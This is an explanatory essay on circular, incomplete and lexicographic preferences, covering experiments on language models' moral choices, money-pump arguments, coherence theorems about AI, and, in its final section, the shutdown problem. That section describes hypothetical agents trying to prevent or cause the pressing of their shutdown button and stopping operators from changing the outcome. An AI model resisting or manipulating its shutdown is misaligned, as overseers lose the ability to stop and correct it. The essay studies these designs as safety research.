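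A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a number) before it produces one. Wasson and colleagues read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token of the answer and treated them as choice probabilities, so they didn't need to ask the same question repeatedly.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the more likely choices in all the pairs fitted a single ranking. A model that chose at random would probably have produced no such sets, because only 0.24% of the possible patterns of choice among seven options fit a ranking. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets.

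Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or which choices formed circles in 26 of 30 cases. With the fourth set of vignettes, Grok ranked physical cruelty as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other.

Position bias can produce a ranking as well as a circle. If each pair listed its two wrongs according to one fixed sequence of all seven, a model that always picked the first situation would produce a perfect ranking, and swapping the situations in every pair would reverse it. This may have happened to Llama 4 on the fifth set, where its two rankings are almost exact opposites. A ranking that appears only when the situations are presented in one order is therefore weak evidence of a scale.

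The most informative cases are the four in which both orders gave the same result. In two, GPT-5.2 produced the same ranking both times. In the other two, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each chose in a circle among the same three vignettes: a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, a staff member interrupting the mayor's speech, and a former US general saying he would never buy an American product. These two are good candidates for a circle that doesn't depend on position. But the test counts a 51% preference the same as a 99% one, so the circles may consist of near-ties.

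### What averaging does

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 choice sets, as studies of AI morality often do. Four of the five models now had a single ranking, with physical cruelty worst and disloyalty least bad. The averages for the same four also fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of Gemini's 12 separate sets did.

Wasson and colleagues write that the averaged rankings match none of the rankings from the separate sets. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but their table shows that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as its ranking for the fourth set of vignettes, in both orders.

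Averaging a model's choices over both orders of presentation can make them fit a mixture of rankings even when the choices in each order don't. Suppose a model picks the first option 90% of the time and sees the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A. Its rates of picking A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 2.7, but a mixture of rankings always gives a total between 1 and 2. With every pair reversed, the rates add up to 0.3, which is also outside that range. The average of the two totals is 1.5, which a mixture can produce. Averaging can't destroy a fit, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture.

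Mazeika and colleagues averaged over presentation orders, which is a sensible way to remove position bias. Averaging over vignettes is riskier because each describes a different act. One example of physical cruelty is swerving to run over a squirrel, and another is hitting a student's hand with a ruler, so a model could reasonably rank them differently against disloyalty. People also rated the physical cruelty as more severe than the disloyalty in all six sets, so the averaged ranking may reflect the choice of examples as much as any ranking of principles.

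### Two findings about mixtures

Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture often predicted choices better than one ranking. In Wasson and colleagues' study, a mixture fitted only 13 of 60 choice sets. The two results may not conflict, because choices can fail the mixture test while following a single ranking, as those of the professor's colleague did. For example, someone who picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time, but A over C only 97% of the time, fails the test. On the third set of vignettes, GPT-5.2 failed in one order even though it followed a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair.

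The two groups also asked different questions. Chawla and colleagues compared how well two models predicted noisy data, so a mixture could be the better model without fitting exactly. Wasson and colleagues had exact probabilities and allowed only for rounding. They also tested each presentation order separately, whereas Chawla and colleagues pooled choices from both orders and all four wordings. Pooling makes a mixture more likely to fit.

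An earlier experiment supports this explanation. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gambles from Tversky's experiment and a later one. They asked about each pair 20 times and pooled the answers from both orders. In 300 tests, they found substantial evidence against a mixture of rankings only 10 times and against a single ranking once. The mixture was usually the better model.

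Some of these passes may mean very little, because a model with no preferences at all would also pass. If a model chose only by position, pooling would turn its choices into 50–50 splits, which fit both a mixture and a single ranking with ties. All 11 failures came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions. The other versions may have passed because they had weaker preferences, but the experiment didn't test this.

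Using first-token probabilities probably explains less of the disagreement. If a model answers immediately, asking it many times should produce choices at roughly the rates those probabilities give, provided the sampling settings match. The two methods can give different results when a model reasons before it answers, because its reasoning can vary between runs and lead to different choices.

### Newer models and models that reason first

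Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off because their method needs the first token of the answer, but Chawla and colleagues let reasoning models finish reasoning before recording a choice. DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B, both trained to reason, still failed the test for a single noisy ranking on all four tasks. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably remove the problem, at least in small models.

Reasoning before answering may reduce position bias. On the occupational tasks in *AI Revealed Preferences*, models that answered immediately had an average bias strong enough that they would choose the favoured position about 92% of the time when the options were equally good. For models that could reason first, the figure was about 64%. But the reasoning models were also more capable on average, and Wang and colleagues didn't test the same model with and without reasoning.

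Wang and colleagues tested the most capable models in these experiments: GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which have all since been superseded. They measured how often circles appeared but did not repeat each choice enough times to distinguish a stable circle from noise. The tests that examined this more closely used GPT-5.2, four other models with reasoning turned off, and open-weight models with at most 35 billion parameters. The experiments therefore do not show whether the strongest models have stable circular preferences.

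## Whether circular preferences are irrational: the money-pump argument

A minority of people probably do have circular preferences, but most decision theorists think no one should. The best-known argument is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay for each trade in a series that leaves them with the option they started with. Such a series is called a money pump. The argument is about how an agent should choose, so it can't show that circular preferences don't exist. But if it works, the lack of a single scale may be a fault in the agent and little evidence about values.

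### The basic pump

Suppose an agent with these preferences holds A and would pay at least 1 to trade any option for one it prefers. A trader offers it C for A plus 1, then B for C plus 1, then A for B plus 1. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with A again, but 3 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can start over.

Frank Ramsey made a similar argument about beliefs in an essay written in 1926 and published in 1931. Someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets, now called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example about preferences in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. The name "money pump" dates from 1965.

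Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the 1955 example. A university offers a job candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (A), and the dean tells her she could instead be an associate professor at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (C). She prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but the higher salary when they differ by $1,000. This threshold rule, like the one Tversky tested, makes her prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The dean charges her $20 for each swap, from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, so she ends up with her original offer and has lost $60.

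The argument doesn't depend on a special link between money and rationality. Gustafsson notes that someone who doesn't care about money does nothing irrational by giving it away. The candidate does care about money, and she ends up with A without her $60, which is worse by her own standards than A with it.

The dean also needs her to be willing to pay something, so Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers A to B would still prefer A if it were very slightly worse. Someone could escape the money pump by refusing to pay even a cent for anything, but then their preferences would hardly guide their choices.

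### Foresight

The candidate lost money because she looked at one offer at a time. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, traces the obvious reply to the philosopher Frederic Schick, who argued in 1986 that she could stop the pump by thinking ahead. The reply assumes that she knows which offers are coming, which is fair because losing money to someone who knows more than you need not mean you are irrational.

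Suppose each trade costs 1 and the trading ends if the candidate refuses an offer. She can use backward induction, which means working out what she would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there.

If she reached the third offer, she would hold B and have paid 2. She prefers A to B by more than the price, so she would accept and finish with A, 3 poorer. So accepting the second offer would leave her with A, 3 poorer, while refusing it would leave her with C, only 1 poorer. She prefers C to A, so she would refuse. The first offer therefore gets her C for a payment of 1, which she prefers to keeping A. She accepts it and refuses the second, so the dean has not pumped her.

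Adding more offers doesn't help the dean. If he plans a fourth offer, again C for A, she would accept the fourth, refuse the third, accept the second and refuse the first, so she keeps A and pays nothing. Two trades around a circle of three always leave her with something she likes less than what she had, so whenever she expects to accept one offer and then stop, she refuses the offer before it. However long the series, she makes at most one trade.

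### Repeated offers

In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz found a money pump that works on people who think ahead. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a simplified version in which only the trade from B to A costs money. The dean makes the same offers in the same order, but a refusal no longer ends the trading. If the candidate refuses an offer, the dean repeats it at the next of the three stages.

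At the third stage nothing comes afterwards, so she would accept whatever he offered. The rest follows from that:

| Situation | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2, holding C, offered B | A, minus the payment | B | Accept |
| Stage 2, holding A, offered C | B | C | Accept |
| Stage 1, holding A, offered C | A, minus the payment | B | Accept |

She therefore makes all three trades and pays for the A she started with, although she saw the whole scheme in advance.

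The argument's weak point is what she assumes about her own future behaviour. To choose at stage 1, she has to predict what she would do after accepting the first offer and after refusing it, and one of those choices is irrational. A person who has just made one irrational choice might make another. Suppose she expects that, if she accepted, she would keep C and refuse B twice. Then accepting leads to C and refusing leads to B, so she should refuse, and the pump fails. Her expectation is consistent with her being rational, because it concerns only what she would do after a mistake.

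### The upfront pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed their own pump to avoid this problem. The candidate again holds A and knows all the offers in advance, but now the trading ends as soon as she accepts one:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a small sum to keep A | She has A, minus the payment | Offer 2 |
| 2. Swap A for B | She has B | Offer 3 |
| 3. Swap A for C | She has C | She keeps A for free |

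At the third offer she would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A at a small price. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays the dean to stop making offers, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three.

This argument works even if she wouldn't stay rational after a mistake. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. She would then still be rational at the second. If refusing that were rational too, she would take C at the third, passing up B for something she likes less, which isn't rational. She would therefore accept B at the second offer. But then refusing the first offer means getting B when she could have had A at a price she is happy to pay, so refusing it wasn't rational.

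The loss can be large. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a version with about 100 million offers, each costing one cent more than the next. If a one-cent difference never changes her preferences between the three jobs, she pays $1,000,000.02 at the first offer, and the dean never makes the others.

She loses money here because she looks ahead. If she looked only at the offer in front of her, she would refuse to pay for A, refuse B and take C, and the dean would get nothing. A trader therefore has to know how she reasons as well as what she prefers. In *A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated*, Gustafsson has since proposed a single scheme for several kinds of reasoner (abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Money pump argument'*).

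### Keeping to a plan

The candidate seems able to escape the upfront pump easily by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and then doing so. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice.

At the third offer, she holds A and the dean offers her C, which she prefers. No more offers will follow, so she risks nothing by accepting. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects several accounts of why she should still stick to the plan. If she simply overrides her preference, she chooses the option she likes less, all things considered. If making the plan changes her preference, she no longer has the circular preferences that the argument was about. She might instead care about keeping to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrational because the reason for making the plan no longer applies by then.

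These replies rest on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open to the agent. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions this principle, because an agent that knows someone is trying to pump it can refuse the trade.

Memory can protect an agent from the upfront pump. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that an agent should never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, once the candidate has turned down A at a price, she can't take B, which she likes less. Having turned down B, she can't take C, so she keeps A for free. Thornley offers the rule for agents with incomplete preferences, who never have to act against a preference to follow it. The candidate does have to, because she would rather have C than A.

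Resolute choice still looks better than Gustafsson allows. The resolute candidate and the one who pays both finish with A, but the resolute one has more money, so she has done better by both candidates' preferences. It is strange to call her the irrational one. But she does better by ignoring one of her three preferences, and her opponents can reply that she shouldn't have a preference she has to ignore to avoid waste.

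Gustafsson also considers a rule he calls self-regulation, under which an agent avoids any step that could rationally lead to a result the agent would never pick from the full list. The candidate would never pick A at a price from a list that also included A for free, so she refuses the first offer. His main reply is that she would then take B, which she likes less than A at a price. This reply depends on separability too, because it assumes that she would take B once the first offer was gone.

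Someone who begins trading without a plan could also stop when she notices the pattern, which would limit her losses from the basic pump, perhaps to one round. This doesn't help against the upfront pump, in which she pays only once, at the start, and so has no pattern to notice.

### Possible losses and actual ones

Very few people encounter a money pump. The trader has to know the agent's preferences, be able to supply all three options, and find an agent who can't or won't walk away. The agent's preferences also have to stay the same throughout the trades. Even then, the sums may be tiny. Tversky's participants would probably have paid very little to trade one of his nearly equal gambles for another.

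Some circular preferences cost people money even when no one is exploiting them. If Quinn's self-torturer could pay to undo all his steps, he might give up everything he had earned, plus some of his savings, to return to where he began. But a person whose circular preferences are about jokes or snacks may never lose anything because of them.

In Gustafsson's view, the chance of meeting a money pump is irrelevant, because the argument isn't meant to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. He assumes that if preferences would force someone to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck.

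The argument relies heavily on this assumption. The possibility of losing money can't be enough to show that a preference is irrational. An eccentric billionaire could fine everyone whose preferences were transitive, and nobody would conclude that transitive preferences were irrational. Gustafsson can answer that the people who paid the fine would have done nothing wrong, whereas the candidate pays for something she knew she could keep. So the argument depends on her payment being a failure of reasoning as well as a loss.

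Someone who wants advice about how to live may still find the assumption too strong. Choosing by a threshold takes less effort than weighing every difference. If the effort saved is worth more than any money lost, keeping the rule seems sensible, even if an ideally rational person with unlimited time would not need it.

Another objection is that money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers seems to pump anyone who likes money. Suppose a trader offers you more money at each step, and you can stop at any time and keep it. Taking one more offer seems better at every step, but if you never stop, you have to return everything and pay a penalty. Gustafsson answers that a person with foresight can't be required to accept every offer. If she expected to accept them all, she would refuse the first, because she would see that accepting it led to the penalty.

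Even someone with ordinary preferences has to forgo a sure gain here, because wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later. Gustafsson concludes that forgoing a sure gain can't by itself be a sign of irrationality. The argument against circular preferences therefore has to rest on the narrower claim that it is irrational to pay someone for what you could have kept.

### Whether capable agents must act as if they had a utility function

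Some AI researchers use money pumps to predict how capable AI systems will behave. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system's preferences can always be represented by a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) that many theorems point to the same conclusion. If capable systems avoid such losses, we can predict their behaviour by treating them as maximising expected utility.

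Thornley sets out the reasoning in two steps. First, theorems are supposed to show that any agent that doesn't act as if it maximised expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. Second, sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't choose dominated strategies. It follows that they will act as if they maximised expected utility.

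Rohin Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the conclusion is too easy to satisfy, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can rank entire histories of the world. An agent that pays to swap A for C, C for B and B for A maximises a function that gives the top score to histories in which it makes those trades. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. The prediction that an agent will be coherent therefore rules out behaviour only if someone first specifies what the agent's preferences are about.

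AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that the agent's actual preferences are what matter. If it wants A and keeps paying to return to A, it is wasting money, even if an observer can invent a function that its behaviour maximises. This seems right, but it means observers can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is under any pressure to change. Thornley describes an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares which flavour it has, it should stop, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants.

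Thornley himself objects that the theorems in the first step don't exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only agents who meet its four conditions, and doesn't show what happens to agents who break them. Dutch books constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem does involve dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to show what these theorems don't, but they depend on premises such as separability, which an advanced agent with a memory need not satisfy.

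The post drew many responses, some of them hostile. *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* quotes Oliver Habryka, who thought the post "does actually seem wrong". Others complained that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing qualified. That is a fair complaint about the post's title, but it doesn't establish the missing theorem.

Yudkowsky asked Thornley for an example of something an agent actually does that is incoherent but not dominated. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* offers a scientist who searches for alien life without knowing whether the result will be a Nobel Prize or an invasion. This example doesn't meet the challenge, because the scientist is choosing under uncertainty and someone with a consistent utility function could make the same choice.

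Much of this dispute concerns incomplete preferences, where Thornley's case is strongest. His opponents have a stronger case against circular preferences. The basic pump works on any agent that will pay something to move from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, if its willingness to trade depends only on what it holds and what is on offer. The proof takes one line. Gustafsson's argument against circular preferences also doesn't assume completeness, unlike his arguments for the other conditions. An agent with circular preferences therefore needs foresight to avoid the basic pump, and a memory or a plan to avoid the upfront one.

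Whether real AI systems will have exploitable preferences is a separate question. Harris, in *Summary*, lists three claims that the philosopher Adam Bales examines in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict what an agent that does this will do. Bales rejects the second because nobody has found a money pump that exploits people who violate continuity. Someone who violates it might pay a penny to remove any risk of death, however small, but they get something for the penny, so the loss isn't guaranteed.

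Bales also doubts the first claim. Its supporters argue that developers and competition will select the most capable systems, and that a system that traders can exploit is less capable. This is plausible for losses that a system often suffers, but selection has little effect on a weakness that never causes a loss. No one tests a chatbot by offering it three trades in a circle, so its developers could easily miss a circle among its preferences. Similarly, according to the first AI Impacts page, the pressure on minds to be coherent may often be too weak to matter.

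The experiments on language models fit a weak pressure against circular preferences at least as well as a strong one. The decline in circles among larger models is probably due partly to less noise, and the researchers didn't train the models on trades. Even if money pumps give developers a reason to remove circles, they don't explain why circles have become rarer so far.

### If every premise holds

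If all of Gustafsson's assumptions hold, including separability and the rule that one possible failure is enough, then circular preferences are irrational, however long the circle. With ten options in a circle, the dean first offers to let the candidate pay to keep the option she has, then offers the other nine in order, and the same backward reasoning leads her to pay at once.

The classic money-pump argument still doesn't establish full transitivity, because it covers only circles made entirely of strict preferences, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Someone might prefer A to B but be indifferent between B and C and between C and A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, and C would need the same number as both. But a trader can't lead her round the circle using only trades she strictly prefers.

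Gustafsson extends the argument with gambles on the colour of a ball:

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

On red, she prefers the outcome of gamble 1 to that of gamble 2, and on white and blue she is indifferent between their outcomes. If she prefers any gamble that is better on one colour and no worse on the others, she prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2. For the same reason, she prefers gamble 2 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to gamble 1, so her preferences form a strict circle that the upfront pump can exploit. The extension depends on that extra principle about gambles, and as an argument for transitivity it also requires complete preferences.

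Without the extension, ruling out strict circles guarantees only a weaker kind of scale. For any finite set of options, some assignment of numbers always gives the preferred option the higher number, but it may also give different numbers to options the agent doesn't rank. In the example above, A could get 3, C 2 and B 1, although she is indifferent between C and each of the others.

The argument also doesn't identify which preference is the mistake. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can break the circle by reversing any one of the three. Reversing the first puts B on top, the second C, and the third A. The dean can't pump money from someone with any of these rankings. Similarly, if Temkin's audiences accept the argument, they have to change at least one of their answers about torture and mosquito bites, but they need some other reason to decide which.

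## Values that cannot be compared

An agent without circular preferences may still lack a single scale of value. It may be unable to rank some pairs of options, which makes its preferences incomplete. Or it may rank every pair but place one good so far above another that no utility function can represent the ranking.

### The small-improvement argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, so perhaps they are equally good. Suppose the law firm then adds $1,000 to the salary. If the careers had been equally good, the legal one would now be better. But someone torn between law and music would probably still be undecided.

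If neither of two careers is better, and a small raise in one would not make it better than the other, then the two are not equally good either, and so they are incomparable. By contrast, someone who is indifferent between two identical job offers will take whichever one adds a dollar.

No utility function fits this pattern. It would have to give law and music the same number, because the person prefers neither career. Law with the raise would need a higher number than law, and therefore than music, but the person doesn't prefer it to music.

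### Four explanations

Philosophers disagree about why the raise doesn't settle the matter, and their explanations have different consequences for a single scale.

| Explanation | How the careers compare | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but the person doesn't know which | A scale may exist |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate whether one is better or they are equal | Several scales fit equally well |
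| Incomparability | Neither is better, they are not equal, and no other relation holds | No scale exists |
| Parity | Neither is better and they are not equal, but a fourth relation holds | No scale exists |

When neither of two careers seems better, ignorance is a natural explanation, because nobody knows how a career will turn out. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with a choice between coffee and tea. Someone who has tasted both may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what fact they could be missing. This is a good reply for drinks, but people have much less authority over which career is better than over what tastes good to them.

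Chang also has an argument that doesn't rely on judging any particular pair. At a low enough salary, a career in law is clearly worse than one in music, and at a high enough salary it is clearly better. If a dollar raise can never turn the worse career into the better one, law must be neither better nor worse at some salary in between. The two can't be equal at that salary, because then 50 cents less would make law worse and 50 cents more would make it better, and those salaries are only a dollar apart.

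The premise about the dollar resembles the claim that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. John Broome and others therefore think that "better" is vague, like "bald", and that the hard cases are borderline ones. Broome argued that this leaves no room for incomparability, using a "collapsing principle": if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better. Other philosophers have offered many counterexamples to the principle, but Elson defends the vagueness view without it.

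Raz thought that some goods are incomparable. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. He denied that companionship is worth more than money, because that would make it irrational for anyone to take the offer. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

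Chang thinks two options can be "on a par". She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, assuming that neither is more creative and that they are not equal. Mozart is clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor, so those two are comparable. The sculptor could be improved in small steps, one respect at a time, until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no small step can make him incomparable with Mozart, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. A fourth relation, besides more, less and equally creative, must therefore hold between them.

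Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that if "comparable" is vague, this argument is another heap argument, and if "comparable" is precise, the argument either begs the question or has no force against opponents. The objection seems right, since anyone who believes in incomparability will expect it to begin somewhere along the chain. But parity and incomparability are equally bad for a single scale, because a utility function can only rank one option as higher than, lower than or equal to another.

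### Lexicographic priority

No utility function can represent a ranking of jobs by safety, with pay used only to break ties, if both vary continuously. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard proof in 1954.

Suppose a utility function u did exist. At any level of safety s, a job that pays $2 an hour beats one that pays $1, so u(s, 2) is greater than u(s, 1). Between any two different numbers there is a fraction, so pick one between these two and assign it to s. At a higher level of safety t, even the $1 job beats the $2 job at s:

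u(t, 2) > u(t, 1) > u(s, 2) > u(s, 1).

The fraction for t is therefore higher than the fraction for s, so every level of safety gets a different fraction. This is impossible, because a continuous line has more points than there are fractions.

A pair of numbers represents these preferences easily. Each job gets the vector (safety, pay), and the job with the higher safety number ranks higher. If two jobs are equally safe, the one with the higher pay ranks higher.

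The problem doesn't arise for a finite list of jobs, but it does arise with as few as three outcomes if the agent also ranks gambles. Suppose someone would rather survive with an extra $10 than without it, but would accept no additional risk of death for money. They rank gambles by the chance of surviving and break ties by the chance of getting the $10. Both chances vary continuously, so Debreu's proof applies. Few people can have such preferences, though, because most actions differ at least slightly in risk, so money would almost never affect what they did.

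### Sets of utility functions

Incomplete preferences need a different representation. Instead of one utility function the agent has several, and it prefers one option to another only if they agree. Two functions are enough for the careers:

| | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 4 | 7 |
| Law | 6 | 3 |
| Law with the raise | 6.1 | 3.1 |

Both functions favour the raise, but they disagree about law and music with or without it.

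In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a version of expected utility theory without completeness. In one of his examples, retold in *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone compares a cup of cocoa with a gamble between coffee and tea. They might prefer the cocoa when coffee is likely and the gamble when tea is likely, but have no preference over a range of probabilities in between. If one utility function puts cocoa 40% of the way up from coffee to tea, and another puts it 60% of the way up, that range runs from a 40% to a 60% chance of tea.

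In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent any preferences over gambles that are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. If the preferences are also complete, one function is enough.

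A single scale can represent incomplete preferences better than circular ones. Averaging the two functions gives music 5.5, law 4.5 and law with the raise 4.6. This scale matches the person's only preference, which is for law with the raise over law without it, but it also ranks music above both, which the person doesn't. When preferences are circular, every scale contradicts at least one of them.

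Rabinowicz notes that items without a common scale might still be represented by vectors of numbers. The result then depends on the rule for comparing the vectors. Under majority rule, the three philosophers scored for depth, elegance and funniness form a circle. If depth takes priority and the other qualities only break ties, Dina comes first, Ellie second and Fumi third. If being at least as good requires scoring at least as high on every quality, no two of them are comparable.

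### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Suppose a musician has job A, and a trader offers to swap it for B, a legal job that is incomparable with A. She prefers neither, so she may accept. The trader then offers to swap B for A−, a musical job slightly worse than A. If A− and B are also incomparable, she may accept again. She ends up with A−, although she could have kept A.

Someone with circular preferences wants to make each trade in the basic money pump. Someone who cannot compare some of her options can also lose through a pair of trades, but only if she happens to accept both, and she could refuse either without acting against a preference. The principle in *Money-Pump Arguments* condemns preferences that force an agent into an irrational choice in some possible situation. To condemn hers, a critic also has to hold that preferences are irrational if they merely allow such a loss.

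Thornley's rule prevents the loss by forbidding an agent to choose anything she likes less than an option she has turned down. After giving up A for B, she refuses A−, which she likes less than A, and keeps B. Broome argues similarly that someone who chooses law over a musical career also chooses it over any worse musical career. He allows her to change her mind, but only if she disowns the earlier choice.

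The rule makes her choices depend on her history. Another lawyer with the same preferences who never had job A could accept A−. This conflicts with Gustafsson's separability principle.

A problem raised by the philosopher Caspar Hare is harder to avoid. A coin flip decides which career someone gets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | Law plus $1,000 | Music plus $1,000 |
| Gamble Y | Music | Law |
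| Gamble Z | Law | Music |

X seems better than Y, because it offers the same chances of the same careers plus $1,000. But whichever way the coin lands, the person doesn't prefer what X gives to what Y gives. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody considers the principle that people shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse, and argues that any plausible theory of incomplete preferences that obeys this principle violates transitivity.

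Gamble X is better than Z by $1,000 whichever way the coin lands, and Z offers the same chances as Y. If the person is indifferent between Z and Y for that reason, transitivity requires them to prefer X to Y, which the principle forbids. An agent with a set of utility functions avoids this conflict by rejecting the principle. It takes X over Y because every function gives X the higher expected utility.

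### Population ethics and high-stakes decisions

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function. The argument starts from theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. One of the simplest, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns four principles that each seem plausible.

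To see the conflict, suppose a million people each have a very high welfare of 100, and any welfare from 1 to 3 counts as very low.

| Change | Principle |
|---|---|
| Raise the million to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1 | Adding lives worth living while benefiting everyone else doesn't make things worse |
| Give everyone a welfare of 2 | If the added group is large enough, equality makes this at least as good |
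| Raise everyone to 3 | An equal population is better if everyone in it is better off |
| Return to the original million at 100 | Some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any with very low welfare |

The first three principles imply that the huge population at 3 is better than the original million. If the original million fits the fourth principle's description, it is also at least as good as the huge population. So every complete and transitive ranking breaks one of the principles.

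Some philosophers reject one principle and accept the consequences. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these answers into a machine while people disagree about which principle to give up. The machine could instead leave some comparisons open. It would have to leave at least two of the four open, because if only one were open, transitivity would settle it.

It could also assign a probability to each comparison. Since every ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1, so at least one is 25% or more. For a circle of n steps, at least one of these probabilities is 1/n or more. The professor who chose between three meeting places was at this limit, because her choice went against each step of the circle a third of the time.

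Eckersley's examples of high-stakes systems include autonomous weapons, risk assessment in criminal justice and software that allocates medical care. When such a system can't rank its options, it could ask a person, choose at random or do nothing. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal.

The theorem proves that the principles conflict, but one of them may be false, in which case a correct ranking could still exist. Eckersley accepts that the probabilities may describe uncertainty about a correct ranking that nobody knows. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to avoid maximising any particular scale than to believe that no correct scale exists.

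Uncertainty doesn't remove the circle either. Suppose four rankings are equally likely, and each breaks a different one of the four principles. Each step of the circle then has a 75% chance of being right, so a system that chooses between two options by always picking the one more likely to be better will go round the circle. This is Condorcet's paradox with moral theories in place of voters.

### Agents that can be shut down

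Incomplete and lexicographic preferences may also be useful to design into an AI system. The shutdown problem is to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem of Thornley's that explains why this is difficult. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it.

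An agent that was indifferent to whether its shutdown button was pressed would have no reason to interfere, but it would start to prefer that the button stay unpressed if finishing its task became slightly more valuable. If the agent instead couldn't rank the two outcomes, a slight improvement to one needn't create a preference, just as a $1,000 raise doesn't settle the choice between law and music. Thornley has therefore proposed training agents to have preferences that are incomplete in this way.

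A gap allows the agent to leave the button alone but doesn't require it to. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* worries that such an agent could adopt a plan that guarantees the button is pressed, or guarantees it isn't, and then stop its operators from changing the outcome.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue separately for both kinds of preference. Their case for incompleteness concerns an assistant that learns what a person wants from the person's choices. A person who has to choose between incomparable options may choose differently each time, and the choices will look like mistakes. In the model, an assistant that is certain what such a person wants never lets them overrule it. They conclude that people should be able to say they can't compare two options.

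One argument for lexicographic priority concerns shutdown. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 25 for obeying a shutdown instruction, and each task it completes is worth up to 10. Three tasks can outweigh the bonus, and any larger finite bonus can be outweighed by enough tasks. An infinite bonus would make the agent useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so it couldn't tell good results from bad ones. A vector avoids both problems by recording obedience in the first number and the value of the work in the second. The second number is used only to break ties in the first, so no amount of work can make up for disobedience.

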